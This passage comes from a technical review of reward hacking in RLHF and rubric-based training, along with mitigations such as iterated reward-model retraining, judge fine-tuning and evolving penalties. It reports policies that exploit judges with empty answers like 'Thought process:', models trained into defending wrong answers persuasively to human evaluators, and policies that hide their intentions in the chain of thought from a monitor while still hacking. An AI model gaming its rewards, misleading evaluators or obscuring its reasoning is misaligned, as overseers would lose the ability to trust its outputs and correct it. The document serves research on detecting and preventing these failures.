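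The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria tended to make more claims, including more incorrect ones, but about the same share of their claims were wrong. The policy may therefore have introduced more errors mainly by saying more. The factual correctness scale counted errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if each claim was as reliable as before.

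The prompt for these comparisons had no rubric, but it listed the qualities to rate and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This instruction favors the original model, and a user who wants thorough coverage might disagree with it. The size of the decline also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rubrics that put more weight on errors would prevent the decline, so the evidence for the explanation is correlational.

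Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1 point with the strong one, and in science by 1.7 and 0.3 points. All four runs used a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.01. At that value, a gain of 0.1 in rubric reward offsets 10 nats of divergence, so the penalty did little to stop the policy from writing longer answers.

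### Judges that accept empty answers

Mahmoud and colleagues' judges gave too much credit to real attempts at an answer, but other judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no, like a rubric with one criterion. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". According to Gupta and Joshi, "Thought process:" eventually made up 94 percent of its outputs.

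Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of reasoning questions. To fine-tune judges to reject such responses, they had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a solution without giving one. They labeled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples.

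| Judge | Average acceptance of empty responses | Highest acceptance of any one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on ordinary grading examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with truncated answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |
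| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned with truncated answers added | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Training on ordinary grading examples accounts for most of the 7-billion-parameter judge's improvement, and adding truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors. The added answers did not make the judge noticeably too strict, since its chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases, but a policy in training can try far more than ten responses.

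Simpler changes were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 78.7 to 2.8 percent on MATH problems, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions. A judge often can't assess answers to medical and writing prompts without the question.

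Newer judges vary widely in how often they accept invalid answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single opening brace as the answer to 84.7 percent of mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the paper's 14 test responses on at most 1.5 percent of problems.

Which response a policy will exploit depends on how often the policy writes it as well as how often the judge accepts it. A policy can learn an empty response only if it sometimes writes one, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the acceptance rate by how often the initial policy produces the response. With 256 responses per training step, an empty response that the policy writes 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns about 3 rewards per step, while one that the policy writes 0.3 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent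 of the time earns about 0.7.

They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce the empty responses at chosen rates, then trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. The response it first used to do so had the highest product in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Blocking that response by rule delayed exploitation by 10 to 20 steps, and then the policy switched to another.

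A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether it would be exploited. A judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while one with 93.3 percent accuracy was exploited in one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted more empty responses. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where GRPO gives more weight to a rare accepted response.

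Without the special fine-tuning, the small policy almost never wrote such responses and did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. But the problem also arose in Zhao and colleagues' run, which had no planted examples. Once a policy finds an opener that the judge accepts on nearly every prompt, shared parameters, which Li and colleagues studied in their multiplication task, could help the opener spread.

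### How much of a program's protection remains

A rubric score is bounded, like a program's verdict, so heavy-tailed errors still can't produce unlimited gains. But a model judge reads the whole text, so wording and format can again affect its verdict, as with the stray brackets on GSM8K. The judge can also become less reliable as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge working without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

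Developers can still use code to check some of the criteria in a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks each criterion as verifiable or fuzzy. Code checks the verifiable ones, such as whether the response gives a particular time or option letter, and a model judges the rest. How much this helps depends on the task. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, about half the weight went to specific factual statements, which are hard to check with code because a response can word them in many ways.

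For the remaining criteria, several judges can replace one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a panel's verdicts as the training reward, partly because single judges are sensitive to the length and order of responses. But different judges often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide only about two independent votes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in judges to study how exploitation begins and test methods for detecting it.

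None of these measures adds a criterion that the rubric lacks. A panel that applied the burn rubric perfectly would still give full marks to the advice about butter. Developers can add penalties during training when they notice new errors, but until then the rubric does nothing to discourage them.

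## Retraining the reward model in rounds

A reward model can improve during training if developers keep collecting labels. They sometimes call this recalibration, a word that also describes a much weaker change to the scores.

### Rescaling and retraining

Rescaling adjusts a reward model's scores until the preference probabilities they imply match how often labelers choose each response. Suppose a reward model gives a padded answer 4 points and a concise one 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this one-point gap implies that labelers prefer the padded answer 73 percent of the time. If they actually prefer it 62 percent of the time, halving every score corrects the prediction, but the padded answer still ranks first.

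Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy reward models in this way. They note that rescaling has no effect on best-of-$n$ sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. They expect little or no effect on reinforcement learning either, because their optimizer, Adam, adapts to the scale of the loss. With a KL penalty, halving every score is equivalent to doubling $\beta$, and the halved scores still favor the padded answer.

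Each round retrains the reward model on labeled outputs from the current policy. If labelers see many padded answers and mostly reject them, the new reward model can rank concise answers above padded ones.

### Why high scores are the least reliable

The first comparisons used to train a reward model come from a policy that has not yet learned to score well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward models became less accurate at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range.

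The base dataset had about 44,000 comparisons, or 88,000 responses. For a rough estimate of the shortage, suppose that the initial policy's scores are normally distributed and that training raises the average score by three standard deviations. Only about 120 responses in the dataset would score at or above the new average. If the two scores in a pair are independent, probably no comparison would be between two such responses. The reward model would have learned to separate good answers from mediocre ones, but it would now have to rank answers that all look good.

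Bai and colleagues tested the reliability of their reward models by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one reward model and scored the outputs with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves came from the same data collection, so the two reward models could share errors that this test would miss.

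### The steps of a round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe retraining as a loop. It starts from a fine-tuned policy $\pi_0$, and round $k$ has six steps:

1. The previous round's policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, writes two responses to each prompt.
2. Labelers choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discards the old ones.
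4. The developer trains a new reward model on the resulting dataset.
5. The developer chooses a starting policy, which can be $\pi_0$, $\pi_{k-1}$ or a mixture of earlier policies.
6. Reinforcement learning optimizes the starting policy against the new reward model and produces $\pi_k$.

The first round is ordinary RLHF. From the second round on, the labels cover responses the previous reward model scored highly, including those it overrated. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can exploit any remaining error until the next labels arrive.

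Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the formula's fitted coefficients, stay the same in every round, and that the distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. Each of $k$ rounds then covers a distance of $d/k$, and the total gain in gold reward is

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

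Compared with one round over the same distance, $k$ rounds add $\beta d \ln k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but the fourth adds only $0.29\,\beta d$. Retraining does not change the $\alpha$ term, so under these assumptions it cannot recover the reward lost to random noise in the scores.

Taken literally, the assumptions allow every round to improve the policy as much as the first did, which cannot continue once the policy's answers are already good. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

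### From Atari games to chat models

Retraining the reward model predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots, continuously updating both the policy and the reward model while people compared short video clips of the policy's behavior. The researchers requested labels less often as training went on, so that doubling the training time roughly halved the rate.

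"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports poor results when the reward model was trained only on labels from the start of training. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies became extremely long. The reward model had learned only part of the task from the early labels.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They retrained the reward model 19 times over a run of 2 million responses, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Because they collected labels faster at the beginning, they did about half of the retraining in the first 30 percent of the run.

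The benefit of retraining depended on the task. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues compared the policy trained with retraining to one whose reward model had trained only on the original model's outputs, using 60,000 labels for each. People preferred the summaries from the policy with retraining for 64 percent of Reddit posts and 65 percent of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71 percent for Reddit. Retraining made no clear difference for continuing a story in a positive or descriptive style, where 5,000 labels were enough. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied considerably and that a gap in the summaries' automatic scores may be largely noise.

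"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommends collecting labels in larger batches instead of updating the reward model frequently. With frequent updates, a bug in labeling, reward modeling or policy training stopped all three. The reward model could also train on careless workers' labels before quality checks caught them. With batches, developers can check the labels first and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

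In each round, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, which would make the new comparisons less informative. To limit this, they collected responses from several snapshots of the policy at once.

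They also tested whether the new data helped only by making the dataset larger. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, one against a reward model fitted to the base dataset and the other against a reward model fitted to a dataset of the same size, with equal shares from the base dataset, best-of-$n$ sampling and policies from earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The benefit therefore came from the kind of responses in the data, though the experiment does not separate the contributions of best-of-$n$ sampling and the trained policies.

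For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million, and trained five versions of its chat model with RLHF. Before training each new version, it collected labels on the latest model's outputs to keep the reward model accurate on them. Meta also changed the training algorithm and added data between versions, so the improvement from one version to the next does not measure the effect of retraining alone.

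Meta's third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. Up to then, each version had learned only from the best responses of the version before it. Training on the best responses from all previous versions fixed the problem. A developer who retrains the reward model also has to make sure the policy keeps its earlier abilities.

### A controlled experiment with four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested the main choices in the loop separately. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy on AlpacaFarm instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers. Each round used 1,000 prompts for new comparisons and 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per method, except for one combination that had four seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 separate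 instructions.

The experiment used a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200 nats, the penalty subtracts 0.02 points from the reward, so the experiment mostly shows what retraining does without a penalty.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed, falling below zero, after the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the initial policy. When the policy restarted from $\pi_0$ in each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed positive even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the comparisons. The proxy and gold scores also moved closer together from round to round.

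### Which comparisons to keep

The researchers compared three ways to build the reward model's dataset. They pooled the comparisons from all rounds, used only those from the latest round, or sampled from every round to keep the total constant. In all three cases they restarted the policy from $\pi_0$ and used only the newest reward model.

Pooling gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample brought only a small further improvement.

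Old comparisons could help because they record errors that earlier policies exploited. Suppose the first policy learns to pad its answers, the labelers reject padding, and the second policy learns to add needless disclaimers. If the next reward model is trained only on the second policy's outputs, and those outputs include few padded answers, the third policy could return to padding. Wolf and colleagues did not test for such cycles, and using only the latest data still improved on the first round.

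A simpler explanation is that pooling provides more data. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the other two. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Wolf and colleagues' first reward model may therefore have been unusually easy to exploit. A larger initial dataset might have made the later rounds look less effective.

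Data quantity can't explain the whole improvement, since the policies trained with only the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse, and their reward model used no more data than in the first round. But the experiment does not show how much of pooling's advantage comes from retraining. To measure that, Wolf and colleagues would have needed a single round with about 4,000 comparisons of the initial policy's outputs, which they did not run.

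### Whether to combine reward models

Each round produces a reward model that developers could reuse. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the reward models: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their parameters into a single network.

Averaging the scores of successive reward models can preserve an old error. If the first model gives an exploit 6 points and the second gives it −1, the exploit averages 2.5 and beats a good answer that gets 2 from both. If the reward is instead the lower of the two scores, the good answer wins by 2 to −1, but a good answer that either model underrates would lose.

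With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of the combinations clearly improved on using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did substantially better than the latest model alone, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the data. Both methods run every reward model on every response, so the computation grows with the number of rounds. Averaging the models' parameters avoids this because only one network has to run.

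### Where each round should start

Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. It discards any bad behavior learned in earlier rounds, but also the useful learning, so each policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows.

The opposite choice is to continue with the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise, interpolation, which averages the parameters of the policy at the start and end of the previous round. If $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are those two sets of parameters, the next round starts from

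$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 0$ every round starts from the original policy, and with $\eta = 1$ it continues from the latest one.

Continuing to train the same policy from round to round did worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score that did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. A policy that restarted each round, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved in every round.

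Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. A new reward model can give the bad responses low scores, but training cannot make better responses more likely until the policy produces some. If nearly all the policy's responses to a prompt share the same fault, the labeled data also contains few responses without it.

Interpolation improved steadily on average over four rounds but still performed worse than restarting. It also did not recover the runs that had overoptimized most. It did better with the larger reward model, and the researchers suggest that it could match restarting after more rounds.

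These results complicate Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that distance from the initial policy adds up across rounds. That assumption fits continuing from the latest policy, which failed here, but not restarting, which worked better.

### What remained after four rounds

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth regardless of the design choices. Average scores may not show all of it, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after normalizing both to the same mean and variance. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

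A low discrepancy would not prove that the two reward models agree. If the gold scores were symmetric around zero, a proxy that flipped the sign of every score would have the same distribution and a discrepancy of zero, yet it would rank the responses in reverse order. The measure can reveal a mismatch, but showing agreement requires comparing the two models' scores for the same responses.

More rounds might not remove the remaining gap. Retraining would settle if the policy trained on a reward model produced data that led to the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to such a reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs.

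Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. Suppose two responses are equally common under the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$. If retraining moves the first response's reward from 0.2 below the second's to 0.2 above it, the first response's probability under the optimal policy jumps from 12 to 88 percent. The next dataset could then look very different from the last.

The experiment also doesn't show how retraining works with human labelers, who disagree with one another and take time. The gold reward model applied the same standard in every round and returned labels immediately. Because the gold model is a neural network, its scores may be unreliable for policies hundreds of nats from the initial one.

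Wolf and colleagues also used small models, and compared only two sizes, 70 million and 160 million parameters. Larger reward models reduced overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they might need fewer rounds of retraining, or leave a smaller gap after four.

### Relabeling old comparisons

When new labels are too expensive, developers can try to make better use of the old ones. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) proposes changing the labels on existing comparisons while the reward model trains. This addresses errors that arise when labelers compare some responses very rarely.

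They illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the training loss keeps falling as its score rises, so without a limit on the scores its lead grows toward infinity. A policy that maximizes the learned reward would then always choose the third response instead of the first.

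Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed label $y_t$ with a mixture of the label and the reward model's current prediction, $\hat p_{t+1}$:

$$y_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,y_t + \lambda\,\hat p_{t+1}$$

Here $y_0$ is 1 if the labeler chose the first response in the pair and 0 otherwise. If $\lambda = 0.7$, as in their language-model experiments, and the prediction stays near 0.5, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one pass through the data and to about 0.55 after two. The single comparison therefore loses most of its influence before the reward model can learn much from it.

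Response pairs that are compared often keep their influence. If the first response wins 73 percent of 1,000 comparisons, the reward model quickly learns to predict that rate. Mixing this prediction into the labels brings the individual labels closer together but leaves their average unchanged.

To test the method on language models, Zhu and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxy reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data. Policies trained on them overoptimized within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept rising for policies whose reward models were trained on the smoothed labels.

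Unlike rescaling, smoothing can change which response ranks first, but it adds no information about responses nobody has compared. It also treats a rare correct label the same as a rare mistake. Zhu and colleagues designed it to handle random variation in the labels and acknowledge that bias could also contribute to overoptimization.

### How often to retrain

Wolf and colleagues kept the round length fixed, so their results do not show whether shorter rounds would work better. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used two rounds of human feedback to train agents that build towers on request. It pooled the data from both rounds but left open how best to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

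Gao and colleagues' formula favors more rounds for the same total distance, but it does not account for a limited number of labeled comparisons. With 4,000 comparisons in total, a developer could run four rounds with 1,000 new comparisons each or sixteen with 250. Shorter rounds would let the developer catch new exploits sooner, but each would add little evidence about them.

Every round also takes time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the approach effective but expensive and slow. Even with simulated labels and a small policy, a four-round run in Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus about 18 hours for scoring by the gold reward model.

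A developer could retrain when the reward model becomes less accurate on fresh comparisons, rather than on a fixed schedule. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. But accuracy also falls when the responses become harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with labelers on 80.7 percent of helpfulness pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent of pairs where they found the difference negligible or were unsure.

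Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy as the responses improved. Their final reward model was 74 percent accurate on pairs from the base dataset, 70 percent on pairs from best-of-$n$ sampling and 67 percent on pairs from trained policies, although its training data included all three kinds.

Comparing snapshots of the policy gives a more direct warning. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare responses from different points in the same run and checked whether the newer policies won as often as the reward model predicted. The policies improved, but their win rates did not match the predictions. If the score keeps rising while newer snapshots stop winning, further training against that reward model is unlikely to help, and the developer needs new labels. The test requires human comparisons, which the developer can add to the next round's training data.

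## Updating the reward during training, and errors that new labels repeat

Wolf and colleagues kept the reward model fixed for 6,000 training steps at a time. A policy can start producing responses that the reward model scores inaccurately much sooner than that, so some methods update the reward while the policy trains. People can't label responses that quickly, so the new information has to come from another source, such as an answer key, old comparisons or another language model.

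### How soon a fixed reward can fail

Su, Han and colleagues (*CORE*, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator against a fixed reward model. The reward leveled off near its maximum within about 20 updates, but the videos had begun to blur by update 15 and had collapsed by update 100.

Su and colleagues then added a training term that keeps the generator close to real videos, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference. The term slowed the failure but did not prevent it. Over 1,000 updates, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while a benchmark score for the amount of motion fell from 68 to 28.

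Language models probably fail more slowly than the video generator. The generator receives the reward model's gradient directly, so each update changes its videos in the small ways that raise the score most. A language model learns only from the scores of responses it has sampled, and it can't change a token by a tiny amount.

### Training the reward model alongside the policy

In *Cooper* (2025), a fixed reward model failed within about 120 steps of training on mathematics. Hong, Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO. The reward model, which was the same size, compared each response with the problem and the correct answer and scored it between 0 and 1. Around step 120, the training reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent. The final results list MATH500 accuracy at 29.7 percent.

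Cooper, their alternative, updates both models in every training step:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, compares the responses with the answer key. The trainer picks one accepted response at random as the good example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites the good example so that it ends in a wrong answer. It tries again until the checker rejects the result, which becomes the bad example.
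4. The trainer updates the reward model to score the good example above the bad one, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as in RLHF. If a problem has no usable pair, the trainer skips it.

With these updates, the average training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy on MATH500 reached 58.05 percent. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training with Cooper gave an average of 58.0 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for the fixed reward model. (The paper prints 38.9 for the fixed reward model's average, which does not match its five scores.) A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy also scored higher with Cooper, at 42.7 percent compared with 24.8 percent for the fixed reward model.

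Cooper's gain over a plain verifier is less impressive. With Math-Verify alone as the reward, the two policies averaged 57.5 and 42.2 percent, each about half a point below its average with Cooper. Cooper needs the same answer key, so its main achievement is making a learned reward model safe to use where a program already works almost as well.

A learned reward model can still be useful there because the checker rejects many correct responses. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96 percent of those that Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 percent of the correct ones. Cooper relies on the checker only for examples it has accepted, which are rarely wrong, and uses the reward model to score responses in unusual formats.

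The reason the updates stopped the hacking is less clear. The bad examples are made by rewriting correct solutions, so the reward model never trains on the policy's actual exploits labeled as wrong. Its accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary answers also barely changed, from 89.4 percent before the policy's training to about 89.7 percent during it. The updates therefore removed a weakness that the benchmark did not measure.

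### Reweighting old comparisons

When no answer key exists, a developer can still improve the reward model using the comparisons already collected. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a method that retrains the reward model on the same labels but gives more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write.

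The method is a form of importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the comparisons, $\pi$ the current policy, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}$$

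The probability of the labeler's choice cancels out of the formula because a labeler is assumed to judge a given pair the same way whichever policy generated it.

Suppose $\pi_0$ wrote long and short responses equally often and the current policy writes long ones 90 percent of the time. A pair of long responses gets a weight of $(0.9/0.5)^2 = 3.24$, a mixed pair 0.36 and a pair of short ones 0.04. The retrained reward model will be better at ranking long responses against each other and worse at ranking short ones, which the policy now rarely writes.

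This trade makes sense only if the reward model is too limited to be accurate everywhere. In a small demonstration, Ackermann and colleagues used a network with just four hidden units to learn a complicated reward over points in a plane. The ordinary reward model soon misled the policy, but with reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible result in three stages.

The weights become extreme for text. If the current policy makes every token of two 300-token responses 2 percent more likely, their pair gets a weight of about 145,000, and a handful of such pairs would determine the whole fit. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's error on the current policy's outputs approaches the lowest achievable level as comparisons accumulate, but their bound on this error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number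 of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold larger weight can require a hundred times as much data.

They therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which turns a weight of 145,000 into 1.01. After each stage of 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model with the flattened weights, reset the KL reference to the current policy and continue training.

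Training in three stages raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.9 percent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 percent, averaged over three runs. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the summaries. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. The gains on chatbot instructions were only about 3 points.

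Most of the improvement may come from resetting the reference. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of the time, PPO with the original reward model and a reset reference won 67.5 percent, and the full method won 68.6 percent after two stages. The 1.1-point difference between the last two is hard to distinguish from noise, since changing the exponent on the weights moved the win rate between 70.0 and 74.3 percent with no clear trend. The weights are so close to equal that the retrained reward model may not differ much from the original.

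Retraining more often, after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples, gave worse results than retraining after every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that PPO needs time after each change to relearn its estimate of the expected reward. This problem may be specific to their setup, because they discard that estimate whenever the reward model changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's latest responses throughout PPO training and reports faster learning.

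Reweighting the old comparisons cannot correct a wrong label or add a kind of response that they lack, so it cannot give the reward model an example of a new trick that the policy discovers.

### Writing penalties for new exploits

A language model can look for reward hacking in the policy's outputs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and subtract penalties from its scores. A second model writes these penalties during training.

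Every five steps, this second model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent responses with their scores and with labels showing whether each scored above or below its group's average. It looks for patterns that the reward model seems to encourage and describes one as a criterion, such as asking several questions at once. It must find the pattern in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list of penalties, and the reward becomes

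$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise. A response with three listed patterns loses 1.5 points. When no response in a training step triggers a penalty, the system drops it from the list.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counseling patients and writing short stories. With the reward model alone, the score on a counseling benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37, although the reward kept rising. With the penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. On a story-writing benchmark, the score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 without the penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. The penalties let the policy improve for longer, but some overoptimization remained.

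The exploits were mostly patterns that would be harmless in a single answer. Without penalties, the share of counseling replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and nearly every story came to include the word "galactic". A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect this repetition, because each "Okay" is acceptable on its own. The second model can detect it by comparing responses to different prompts, but the penalty it writes then applies to every "Okay", including those a good counselor would use.

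The penalties also come late, because the second model can describe a habit only after it has spread far enough to appear in a sample of 32 responses. If a trick appears in 1 percent of responses, the chance that at least two of the 32 contain it is only about 4 percent at each check. The second model may never list errors that look like good answers to it, such as a plausible but false claim about a medication.

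### When evaluators accept the wrong answer

People can miss errors too, and training can make this more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

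For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and another against a reward model fitted to general chat preferences. For programming, where they had too few human judgments, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the problem's suite. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, usually simple ones.

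| Task and training reward | Wrong responses accepted, before and after training | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the responses were hardly more correct. Evaluators of the trained programming model spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap.

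The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. When answering questions, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. The persuasion therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

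The study used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and gave evaluators strict time limits. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues did not train a new reward model on the verdicts they collected, but we can estimate the likely effect if we assume that a reward model's score for a wrong answer is the logarithm of the odds that an evaluator accepts it. The score is $\ln(0.410/0.590) = -0.36$ at an acceptance rate of 41.0 percent and $\ln(0.651/0.349) = 0.62$ at 65.1 percent. Retraining on the newer verdicts would therefore raise the score of wrong answers by almost one point.

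Training a policy against a monitor can also teach the policy to mislead it. Wang and colleagues discuss 2025 experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a language model detected hacking in programming tasks by monitoring the policy's chain of thought. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, policies could learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought while continuing to hack.

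### How a policy and its reward settle on the same error

According to Wang and colleagues, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often stabilize their blind spots instead of removing them. This can happen even with honest labelers, because if all of a policy's outputs contain the same mistake, comparing them gives no information about that mistake.

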